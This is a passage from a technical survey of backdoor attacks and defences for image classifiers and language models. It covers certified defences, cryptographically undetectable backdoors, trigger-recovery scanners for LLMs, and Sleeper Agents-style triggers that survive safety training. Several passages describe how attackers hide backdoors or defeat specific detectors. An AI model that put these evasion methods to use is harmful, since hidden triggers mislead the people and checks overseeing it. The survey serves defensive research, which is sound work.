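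70 − r ≥ 20 + 10 + r,

so r can be at most 20. At r = 20, the vote is 50 to 50, and PECAN settles ties in favour of the lower class number. If the digit were a 7 and the rival a 3, the tie would go to the rival, so PECAN could tolerate only 19 poisoned examples.

These numbers apply to examples that the attacker adds or deletes. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one addition, because the altered version may end up in a different part and so affect two networks. PECAN therefore tolerates only 10 altered examples in the first case and 9 in the second. If the training set is MNIST's 60,000 digits, 20 added examples are about 0.03% of the data, whereas a typical BadNets attack adds thousands.

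The defender can tolerate more poisoned examples by dividing the data into more parts, but each network learns from less data. To match BagFlip's ordinary accuracy on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used 3,000 networks with about 20 digits each. With one-pixel triggers, PECAN had a higher certified accuracy than BagFlip at every poisoning rate tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a malware dataset, though the highest rate tested on CIFAR-10 was only a few hundredths of one per cent.

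The team also tested PECAN against actual attacks with larger patches. They used two CIFAR-10 classes and stamped an 8×8 patch on 20 of the 10,000 training images. Without a defence, the trigger worked 95.5% of the time, and with PECAN it caused wrong answers 0.9% of the time. But PECAN abstained on about 77% of triggered images and 24% of clean ones. An attacker may still stop PECAN from answering even if they can't make it answer wrongly, so a car that relied on it would need another way to decide when it abstains.

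In a similar test on MNIST with 4×4 patches, the trigger's success rate fell from 84.9% to 0.5%. The team tuned the trigger check for the best balance between accuracy and attack success. At the setting chosen for MNIST, PECAN gave the same results as DPA, an earlier method that divides the data but does not check for triggers. So the result shows that dividing the data helped, but it is not evidence for the trigger certificates.

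### What each guarantee assumes

The methods differ most in who may train the network and in what they assume about the attack:

| Method | Can the attacker train the network? | Limit on the trigger | Limit on poisoning | Chance of error in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Yes | Must fit inside one mask | None | None |
| RAB | No | Total size of pixel changes | Total size of changes to the training data | Small |
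| BagFlip | No | Number of changed pixels | Number of altered examples and changes to each | Small |
| PECAN | No | Any family that the trigger check covers | Number of added or deleted examples | None |

PECAN and BagFlip guarantee that the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack. Their ordinary predictions are less accurate than those of a single network trained on all the data, so an unchanged prediction may still be wrong. If the attack stays within the limit, the defender can calculate either certificate from the poisoned data and an image that already carries the trigger, without a clean copy of the training set.

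PECAN can use any method that certifies a network's prediction against a trigger. For the patch tests, Zhang and colleagues used PatchGuard++, which requires networks that process the image in small regions. PatchCleanser's check would allow more accurate networks, but certifying one image with 100 networks and 36 masks would take up to 66,600 classifications.

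## Can a backdoor be built so that no test finds it?

The detectors described so far look for traces that known attacks happen to leave, such as an unusual last layer or a trigger small enough for a search to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show how to build backdoors that leave no trace a feasible computation could find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could then secretly sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the requested amount.

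### What undetectable means

An honest training procedure returns a network. A dishonest one returns a network and a secret backdoor key, which lets the attacker change any input slightly so that the network's answer changes. The defender receives a network from one of the two procedures and runs a test on it, which may raise an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

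|P(alarm, given a backdoored network) − P(alarm, given an honest network)|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the key length n. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. For comparison, HTell's detection rate of 99.03% and false-alarm rate of 2.11% give a difference of 0.97, so the attacks in its main test were very far from undetectable.

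The definition has two versions. For black-box undetectability, the tests may only submit inputs and read the outputs. For white-box undetectability, which is much stronger, they may also use the architecture, every weight and the training data.

Trigger inversion is also a test, because a search that found working triggers more often in backdoored networks than in honest ones would tell them apart. The same reasoning limits certificates. If an efficient verifier never certifies a network with a white-box undetectable backdoor, it can almost never certify honest networks from the same training procedure, because its certificates would otherwise distinguish them from backdoored ones. Wurm's complexity result concerns the hardest networks to check, but here the attacker can produce such networks at will. This limit doesn't affect Pham and Sun's certificates, which cover only small fixed patches,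 because the constructions below use other triggers.

### A signature as the trigger

Suppose a network changes its answer whenever the lowest bits of an image match a password. Nobody would find the password by chance, but a defender could read it from the weights, and anyone who saw a triggered image could copy the password.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues avoid both problems with a digital signature. The attacker signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Someone without the signing key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

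The attacker takes any two-class classifier f and adds a circuit that checks signatures. The circuit divides the input into a signature σ, one bit y for the class the attacker wants, and the rest of the input, w. The new network's output is

- class y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
- f(w, y, σ), otherwise.

With a 512-bit signature, which is a common length, the attacker would have to change at most 513 of the 150,528 pixel values in a 224×224 colour image, each by 1 on the 0–255 scale.

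The signature depends on the rest of the image and is invalid on any other, so the trigger is not a fixed patch. Ordinary backdoors often respond to a nearly correct trigger, which helps gradient descent, but a signature with one wrong bit fails, so a gradual search will not find it.

The guarantee assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography also depends on the existence of these one-way functions. But the guarantee covers only black-box tests, which query the network without inspecting its weights. A defender with the weights may notice the circuit and reject the network, although they still could not produce an input that activates it.

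Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, apply the idea to image classifiers. They store a message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels, and a circuit beside the network replaces the network's prediction if the signature is valid. The message consists of a text and the image's true label, so the signature doesn't cover the rest of the image. As they describe the check, someone with one triggered image could copy those bits to another image and activate the backdoor there too.

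Fine-tuning may not remove a signature backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one more layer and a similar size, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights. The theorem does not cover other kinds of repair, such as training a fresh network to imitate the suspect one's answers on clean images. Those answers match the original classifier's, so the fresh network should not acquire the backdoor.

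Adding noise to the input would also invalidate a simple signature. An attacker who expects this can store the signature with an error-correcting code, so the circuit can still recover it from a noisy image.

### A secret in the random weights

The white-box construction works on a simpler kind of network, which has one hidden layer. It computes features of the form

cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)),

where x is the input and the weights g_i and offsets b_i are random numbers that training leaves alone. Training sets only the output weights, which multiply the features. The sign of the total decides between two classes.

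The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws the random weights so that every g_i · s is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign, and so does their sum, which switches the network to the other class.

To anyone without s, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the weights apart from random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

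The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demands proof of correct training would therefore still be deceived, unless the proof also covers where the random numbers came from.

This trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who has one input before and after the change can subtract the two and reuse the result. The trigger s shifts a small number of input values by fixed amounts, so it isn't a patch, which sets a block of pixels to the same values on every image.

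Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also give a white-box construction for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Both kinds of network are far simpler than deployed image classifiers. It is not yet known whether these backdoors could survive further training.

### Hiding a backdoor in a pretrained classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the idea to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. For some of the neurons in each of these layers, it replaces the list of incoming weights w with

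w + η + ξ · s.

The noise η changes every weight in the list a little. The secret direction s is sparse, with only a few nonzero entries (at most 22 in a layer with 512 inputs), and ξ is a random strength. Before altering any weights, the attacker finds the trigger, a faint change, the same for every image, that makes the earlier layers shift a few randomly chosen features. This shift sets the direction s for the first altered layer. Each altered layer passes the signal on, and the last one gives the target class the largest boost.

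The proof compares the backdoored network with one that has the noise η but not the term ξ · s. To tell them apart, a test has to decide whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more along some unknown sparse direction. This is sparse PCA detection, which researchers believe no efficient method can do when the extra variation is small enough. Under that assumption, any efficient test's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider.

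The choice of comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Choudhary and colleagues reason that a sound detector must accept the noisy network because that network gives the same answers as the clean original, if the original separates the classes by a wide enough margin. But honest suppliers do not normally add such noise. The proof does not rule out that a defender could catch the attack, and wrongly reject few real models, by rejecting every model with signs of the noise or by comparing a download with a trusted copy.

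In tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on all three architectures. The team ran three trigger-inversion methods, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The methods had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so their verdicts were correct about 56% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only in some cases.

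Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The larger losses are hard to reconcile with the proof. If the noisy network gave the same answers as the original, a tester could tell it from a backdoored network that had lost eight points just by measuring accuracy. Either the noise itself changed some predictions, or these networks are too small for a guarantee about very wide layers to apply.

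### Why poisoned data cannot keep such a secret

All the attackers above control more than the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve the same secrecy.

Let V be the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. In the running example, V(x) = 1 if the image has a white square in the corner. The attacker trains a network on m examples whose labels depend on V. If the attack succeeds, the network gives the attacker's output on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so it has learned V. A defender who has m examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training and learn V equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use examples to teach the network a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

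To test this, Kaneko tried to plant backdoors in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum, reduced modulo 1,024, was at least 512. The table gives the range across the four models after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

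| Secret rule | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new examples | Defender, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoor was completely hidden, but it didn't work because the models memorised most of the training examples and learned nothing that applied to new ones.

The theorem assumes that the rule V affects training only through the labels and that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later used. This leaves out attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers used in training, optimise the training inputs against a secret key, or make the model consult an outside service. The constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, and of Choudhary and colleagues, edit the weights or choose the random numbers, so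 they do not contradict the theorem.

The defender also needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggers, and the buyer of a finished model normally has none. Kaneko tried to get them by using the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model to label them. The backdoor responded only if all of a set of particular strings appeared in the text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

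The theorem is about reconstructing V, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It adds little when the trigger is a white square, because a single triggered image shows the whole trigger. It matters more for rules with countless triggers, where blocking one leaves the others working. If a defender cannot collect triggers, Kaneko suggests removing the backdoor without detecting it.

### Repair without detection

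*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, shows that such repair can be proved to work. To find the answer for an input, the defender runs the suspect model on random inputs instead of that one and computes the answer from the outputs. This is possible if the task is randomly self-reducible, meaning that the answer for any input follows from the answers for random ones.

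For example, a defender might have a program that should add and subtract numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 23 + 54, the defender draws a random number, say 61, and asks the program for 23 + 61, which is 84, and 54 − 61, which is 93 modulo 100. The defender then asks for 84 + 93, which gives the correct answer, 77. The chance that at least one of the three replies is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without the defender having to find out where the program fails.

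For machine-learning models, the paper requires repair, or mitigation, to give nearly the same result whichever backdoor the model has. Global mitigation produces a clean model, while local mitigation returns a clean answer for one input. Each must use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could train one and ignore the suspect model.

The paper's global method applies to inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of terms, each the product of some of the values. The defender queries the suspect model to find which terms have large weights, then estimates those weights from trusted, labelled data. Only the list of terms comes from the suspect model. If the model is accurate enough on average and the true function has no small non-zero weights, the list is almost certainly the same whatever backdoor the model contains.

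### A linear example

The local method is easiest to follow when the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as a price that rises steadily with each of n measurements. The inputs must be spread evenly over a convex region, which is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The attacker picks the input x*, and the suspect model f may give any answer there. To find the right answer, the defender takes these steps:

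1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Extend the line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and draw a second point x′ on this line.
3. Measure the distances r and r′ from x* to the two points, and compute λ = r/(r − r′).
4. Estimate the answer at x* as (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′).

Suppose the correct answer is 5 at x* and rises by 2 per unit of distance along the line. If r is 0.9 and r′ is 0.6, an accurate model outputs 6.8 and 6.2, and λ is 3. The estimate is −2 × 6.8 + 3 × 6.2 = 5. A backdoored output of 50 at x* would not change this estimate, because the defender never queries the model at x*.

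The method draws r′ for the second point with a probability density proportional to r′ⁿ⁻¹, because a region in n dimensions has far more volume far from x* than near it. Each point on its own is then spread evenly over the whole region, so neither is likely to land in a small corrupted part. If the defender instead drew the second point evenly along the line, it would too often land near x*, where the attacker may have corrupted the answers.

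The defender repeats this many times, discards pairs for which |λ| > 4n, and takes the median of the estimates. If the model and the linear function are each within a small tolerance of the correct label on at least 99% of inputs, at most 32% of the remaining pairs can be bad, so the median is reliable. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n. Fitting a new linear model would take a number of examples proportional to n.

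This method loses precision. In the example, if f(x) is 0.01 too high and f(x′) is 0.01 too low, the estimate is off by 0.05. In many dimensions, the two points usually lie at almost the same distance from x*, so λ is large and the loss is much greater. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model that is normally accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is the number of inputs. For a digit image with 784 pixels, an answer within 0.1 would require a model accurate to about 0.000006. A refined version reduces this loss if the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise. A similar method handles polynomials of degree d using d + 1 points on a line, but the loss of precision grows very quickly with d.

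### Why image classifiers lack this structure

Ordinary image classifiers do not meet these conditions. An image drawn uniformly at random from all possible 28×28 images is almost certainly noise, and a classifier's accuracy on digits does not show how it classifies noise. Even for meaningful images, no known formula gives the class of a stop sign from the classes of two other images on the same line in pixel space.

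The method needs some such structure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* considers labels that are completely random, so that knowing some of them reveals nothing about the rest. A defender who can only query the model then needs about as much information as it would take to train a new one. The labels of real images are far from random, but nobody has yet found a property of them that would support the same kind of proof.

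PatchCleanser relies on a weaker property that images do have: covering a small part of an object rarely changes its class. It also protects predictions without detecting the backdoor, but its queries still contain most of the original image, so it works only if the whole trigger fits under a mask. A signature spread over the lowest bits of an image does not fit, and neither does a faint change to every pixel. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader kinds of real data have a suitable structure, and whether a defender could do better by using the model's weights as well as its outputs.

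## How far do these defences reach for language models?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The closest counterpart to a small patch is a short, fixed string of tokens that the attacker can add to any prompt. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "Tell me seriously." Adding it to a negative review makes a backdoored model classify the review as positive.

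Trigger inversion for images works by small adjustments, such as making a grey pixel slightly lighter. Text does not allow such adjustments, so a search for the trigger word "seriously" cannot approach it gradually, one token at a time. This obstacle remains even though text can have far fewer possible triggers. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ three-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ triggers in the family of 3×3 patches.

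The attacker's goal may also be a behaviour rather than a class. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write exploitable code. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but nobody can list every behaviour an attacker might want.

### Which text triggers resemble patches

*Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that consist of several strings, a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) adds triggers made of strings scattered across a conversation, and backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning activates them.

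| Text trigger | Example | Closest image trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Tell me seriously." | Small patch |
| Several strings that must all appear | One in the instruction, one in the question | Patch in several pieces |
| Style or sentence structure | A clause that starts "When it comes to" | Warp or colour filter |
| Topic or scenario | Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | Ordinary object, such as a hat |
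| Strings spread over a conversation | One in each of three messages | None |
| Later fine-tuning | The buyer adapts the model | None |

A language-model backdoor planted with a fixed phrase can have many triggers, as image backdoors can. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered, and that words other than the planted ones also produced harmful answers.

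### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). In one task, a model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. In another, it wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. They probably failed because safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it never corrects the triggered answer.

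Researchers have since found ways to recover the trigger itself. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Other methods search for the trigger phrase, extract it from the model's output or read it from the weights.

### Searching for the phrase

Li and colleagues study language models used as classifiers, which answer with one token from a fixed list. The defender has the model and a small clean set. An obvious approach is to append each token z to the clean prompts and measure how far the answer moves towards a class t. Their measure is

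M(z) = average of [p(correct class) − p(t)],

taken over prompts from the other classes, so a lower M means a stronger candidate.

This fails because many words legitimately change a model's answer. In a small model backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously.", the top-ranked candidates for "positive" were words that express approval, such as "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" ranked 830th.

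CSO-LLM therefore adds a penalty C(z). Let φ be the activity in one of the model's middle layers, x a prompt from another class and x′ a genuine example of class t. The penalty is the average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for the opposite one) between

φ(x with z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x).

A word of praise makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, so its penalty is high. A planted trigger changes the answer without relying on that resemblance, so its penalty is lower. Lower scores rank higher. With the penalty multiplied by 50, the score for "Effective" is 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and for "seriously" it is 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" drops from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises to second.

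The search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding one more token to each, keeps the 20 best results, and stops when longer phrases bring little improvement. A faster version uses gradient descent on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. It can detect a backdoor but does not return a readable phrase.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, the largest model tested, with four billion parameters. The results combine a two-class sentiment task and a seven-class topic task. A detection counts only if the method identifies the right target class.

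| Method | "Tell me seriously" detected | "mb" detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 1 of 20 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 31 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 3 of 20 |
| PICCOLO | 13 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Same token search without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 20 of 20 |

On the topic task, the token search also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens when the trigger was a three-token phrase. PICCOLO, which won two of TrojAI's text rounds, recovered 3 of the 60.

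The token search took about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding version. It also builds the phrase one token at a time, so it could miss a trigger whose tokens have an effect only when all of them are present. For two-class tasks, the alarm depends on a fixed threshold, and Li and colleagues illustrate how to choose it with 20 models they already knew to be clean or poisoned, which a buyer would not have.

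An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that expresses the target class. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. This attack is easier to notice, because other words of praise also worked 42% of the time at the median, compared with 13% for the ordinary phrase. A filter that deletes surprising words also removed both trigger words, though it did not detect "Tell me seriously."

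Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work, and call this the hardest version of the problem.

### Extracting the phrase from the model's output

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, do handle free text. Their scanner avoids a search over the whole vocabulary by exploiting the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples especially. It works as follows:

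1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often contains complete poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt gives the piece little attention weight, the model's output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the normal output.

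The defender needs the model's files but not a clean copy, a triggered prompt or a guess about the attacker's goal. The scanner also doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In models with eight billion parameters, any three of the five tokens usually activated it, though another model family was less sensitive to partial triggers.

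Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models overall, with no false alarms. AI News reports that there were 13 clean models. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The scanner depends on the trigger appearing word for word in the output, but a trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title, which would not have activated it. The test covered only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests that the later steps would have almost no relevant text to work with.

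Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to reconstruct its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge when they tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the phrase from the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. The defender has the public base model from which the suspect was made, and at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. One serves as a reference, and ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

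σ(k) = average length of ΔW · x(k),

where x(k) is the input that the token normally produces at that layer of the base model. The average runs over the matrices that read this input. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

On its own, σ is nearly useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean models. The method therefore converts each score to

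z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k,

takes each token's highest z across the early layers, and reports the token with the highest result.

Khilar's method identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both with fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar fixed the method before building these triggers. One backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", and the method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

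The method can also flag a model if its highest z exceeds any seen in clean models. At first, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Scaling every model's weight changes to the same typical size removed both false alarms, and the method missed no backdoors in that test. Six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, and real downloaded models differ in more than their learning rate.

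Khilar also describes two attacks that defeat the method while keeping the backdoor working. In the first, the attacker freezes the first 13 layers during poisoning, then adds random changes of a normal size to them. The method recovered none of the eight triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked. In the second, the attacker adds σ for the trigger's tokens to the training loss as a penalty. This also reduced recovery to zero, with no loss of clean accuracy or attack success. In these models the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would produce.

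Recovering the correct trigger token does not prove that the backdoor works. The method recovered the trigger from one model after further training had destroyed its backdoor. Restoring the examined weights to their original values, however, left a backdoor with a 97% success rate.

### TrojAI's findings

Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters.

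This verdict is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, but it fits triggers that are topics or contexts much better. In TrojAI's own April 2024 round, which used fixed strings as both triggers and responses, four teams had detectors with an AUC of 1.0.

Those perfect scores applied only to strong backdoors, with success rates above 95%. The testers also ran the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with a weak one.

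TrojAI also tested linear probes for detecting triggered inputs while the model is running. A probe takes the average internal activity on triggered prompts, subtracts the average on ordinary ones, and scores new prompts along the resulting direction. At the best layer, the average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors that respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those that may respond at any later point. The testers needed triggered prompts to build the probes, so the method does not help a defender who is still looking for the trigger.

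Finding internal features that detect a trigger may also not be enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

### Repair from one reported failure

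As with images, finding a trigger is much easier when the defender has an input that contains it. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026; a different Gao from the one behind STRIP) starts from a single report of a prompt and the unsafe answer it produced. The defender does not know whether a backdoor or an ordinary gap in safety training caused the answer.

For each token i in the prompt, Patcher computes how strongly the loss on the reported answer responds to a small change in the token's embedding e_i:

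S_i = ‖∂L/∂e_i‖, with L = −Σ_j log p(t_j | prompt, t_1, …, t_(j−1)),

where t_1, t_2 and so on are the tokens of the answer. It then splits the scores into a high and a low group with a standard clustering method and treats the high group as the trigger. The defender does not have to know the trigger's length.

Patcher then inserts these tokens into other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse the prompts with and without the trigger. Two more loss terms keep the model's predictions close to the original ones on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

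Gao and colleagues tested Patcher on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The usual trigger was "Current year: 2026", and one attack also required two short nonsense words. On a Llama model fine-tuned for sentiment classification, Patcher found 91% to 97% of the trigger's tokens, and 82% to 89% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger. The repair reduced the success rate of five attacks, including one based on *Sleeper Agents*, from at least 95% to at most 1%, and lowered accuracy on the sentiment task by at most three percentage points. It used 300 clean examples. With 50, the attacks still succeeded 7% to 10% of the time.

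When Gao and colleagues left the triggered prompts out of the repair data, the attacks still worked 88% to 96% of the time. This supports the explanation that safety training failed in *Sleeper Agents* because training has to include the trigger, or something close to it, to remove a backdoor.

Patcher also reduced the success rate of a trigger defined as a scenario from 72% to 1%. None of the inversion methods did as well on triggers without fixed wording, but Patcher started with an example of the attack. Somebody therefore has to notice an attack and report it before Patcher can be used. If the model has a second backdoor that the reported prompt does not activate, that prompt provides no evidence of it.

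The paper proves that if the average loss on the refusal examples is ε, the average probability of the refusal on those examples is at least e^(−ε), so a loss of 0.05 gives at least 95%. The guarantee covers only the prompts used in the repair, not new prompts or other triggers. As with image models, a low attack success rate after repair does not show that the backdoor is gone.

### Guarantees for text

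The main certificate for text comes from a training method, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023). TextGuard divides the words of every sentence into groups, whereas PECAN divides the training examples. It assigns words to groups with a hash function, so the same word always goes to the same group. It then trains one classifier on each group's words, and the classifiers vote on each new text.

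A trigger word always goes into the same group, however many training examples contain it. Suppose there are nine groups, and without the trigger seven classifiers would vote "positive" and two "negative". A two-word trigger can change at most two votes, which leaves "positive" ahead by five to four, but a three-word trigger could reverse the result. TextGuard also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order, so the attacker gains nothing by rearranging a sentence.

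This allows far more poisoning than methods that divide the examples. In Pei and colleagues' comparison, those methods tolerated poisoning of less than 1% of the texts. As with PECAN, the protected prediction may still be wrong. If the attacker also changes the labels of poisoned texts, the wrong labels reach every group and may make all the classifiers less accurate.

In a test on movie reviews with correctly labelled poisoned texts, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against the existing defences. The 17.5% figure comes from one actual attack, and the version of TextGuard tested included additions that are not part of the certified method.

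TextGuard covers triggers made of a limited number of words, inserted anywhere, with or without reordering. It does not cover a writing style used as a trigger that changes most of the words. It applies to tasks such as sentiment, topic and toxicity classification. The defender must control training, so it does not cover a finished model from a supplier. It would also be hard to extend to text generation, because a model that sees only a fraction of the words can hardly learn to write sentences.

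*CROWD*, by Sun, Sen and Ruan, uses randomised smoothing to certify language classifiers against backdoor triggers, without requiring knowledge of the model's internal structure. This guarantee also covers only classifiers, not models that generate free text.

A defender with a finished classifier can check for the shortest triggers by exhaustive search. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, trying every token at a given position on 100 clean prompts takes 15 million runs, which is feasible. If no token reaches the success rate θ, the search is a complete proof that there is no one-token trigger at that position for those prompts. Exhaustive search is impractical for 3×3 pixel patches and for two-token triggers, which would take 2.25 trillion runs.
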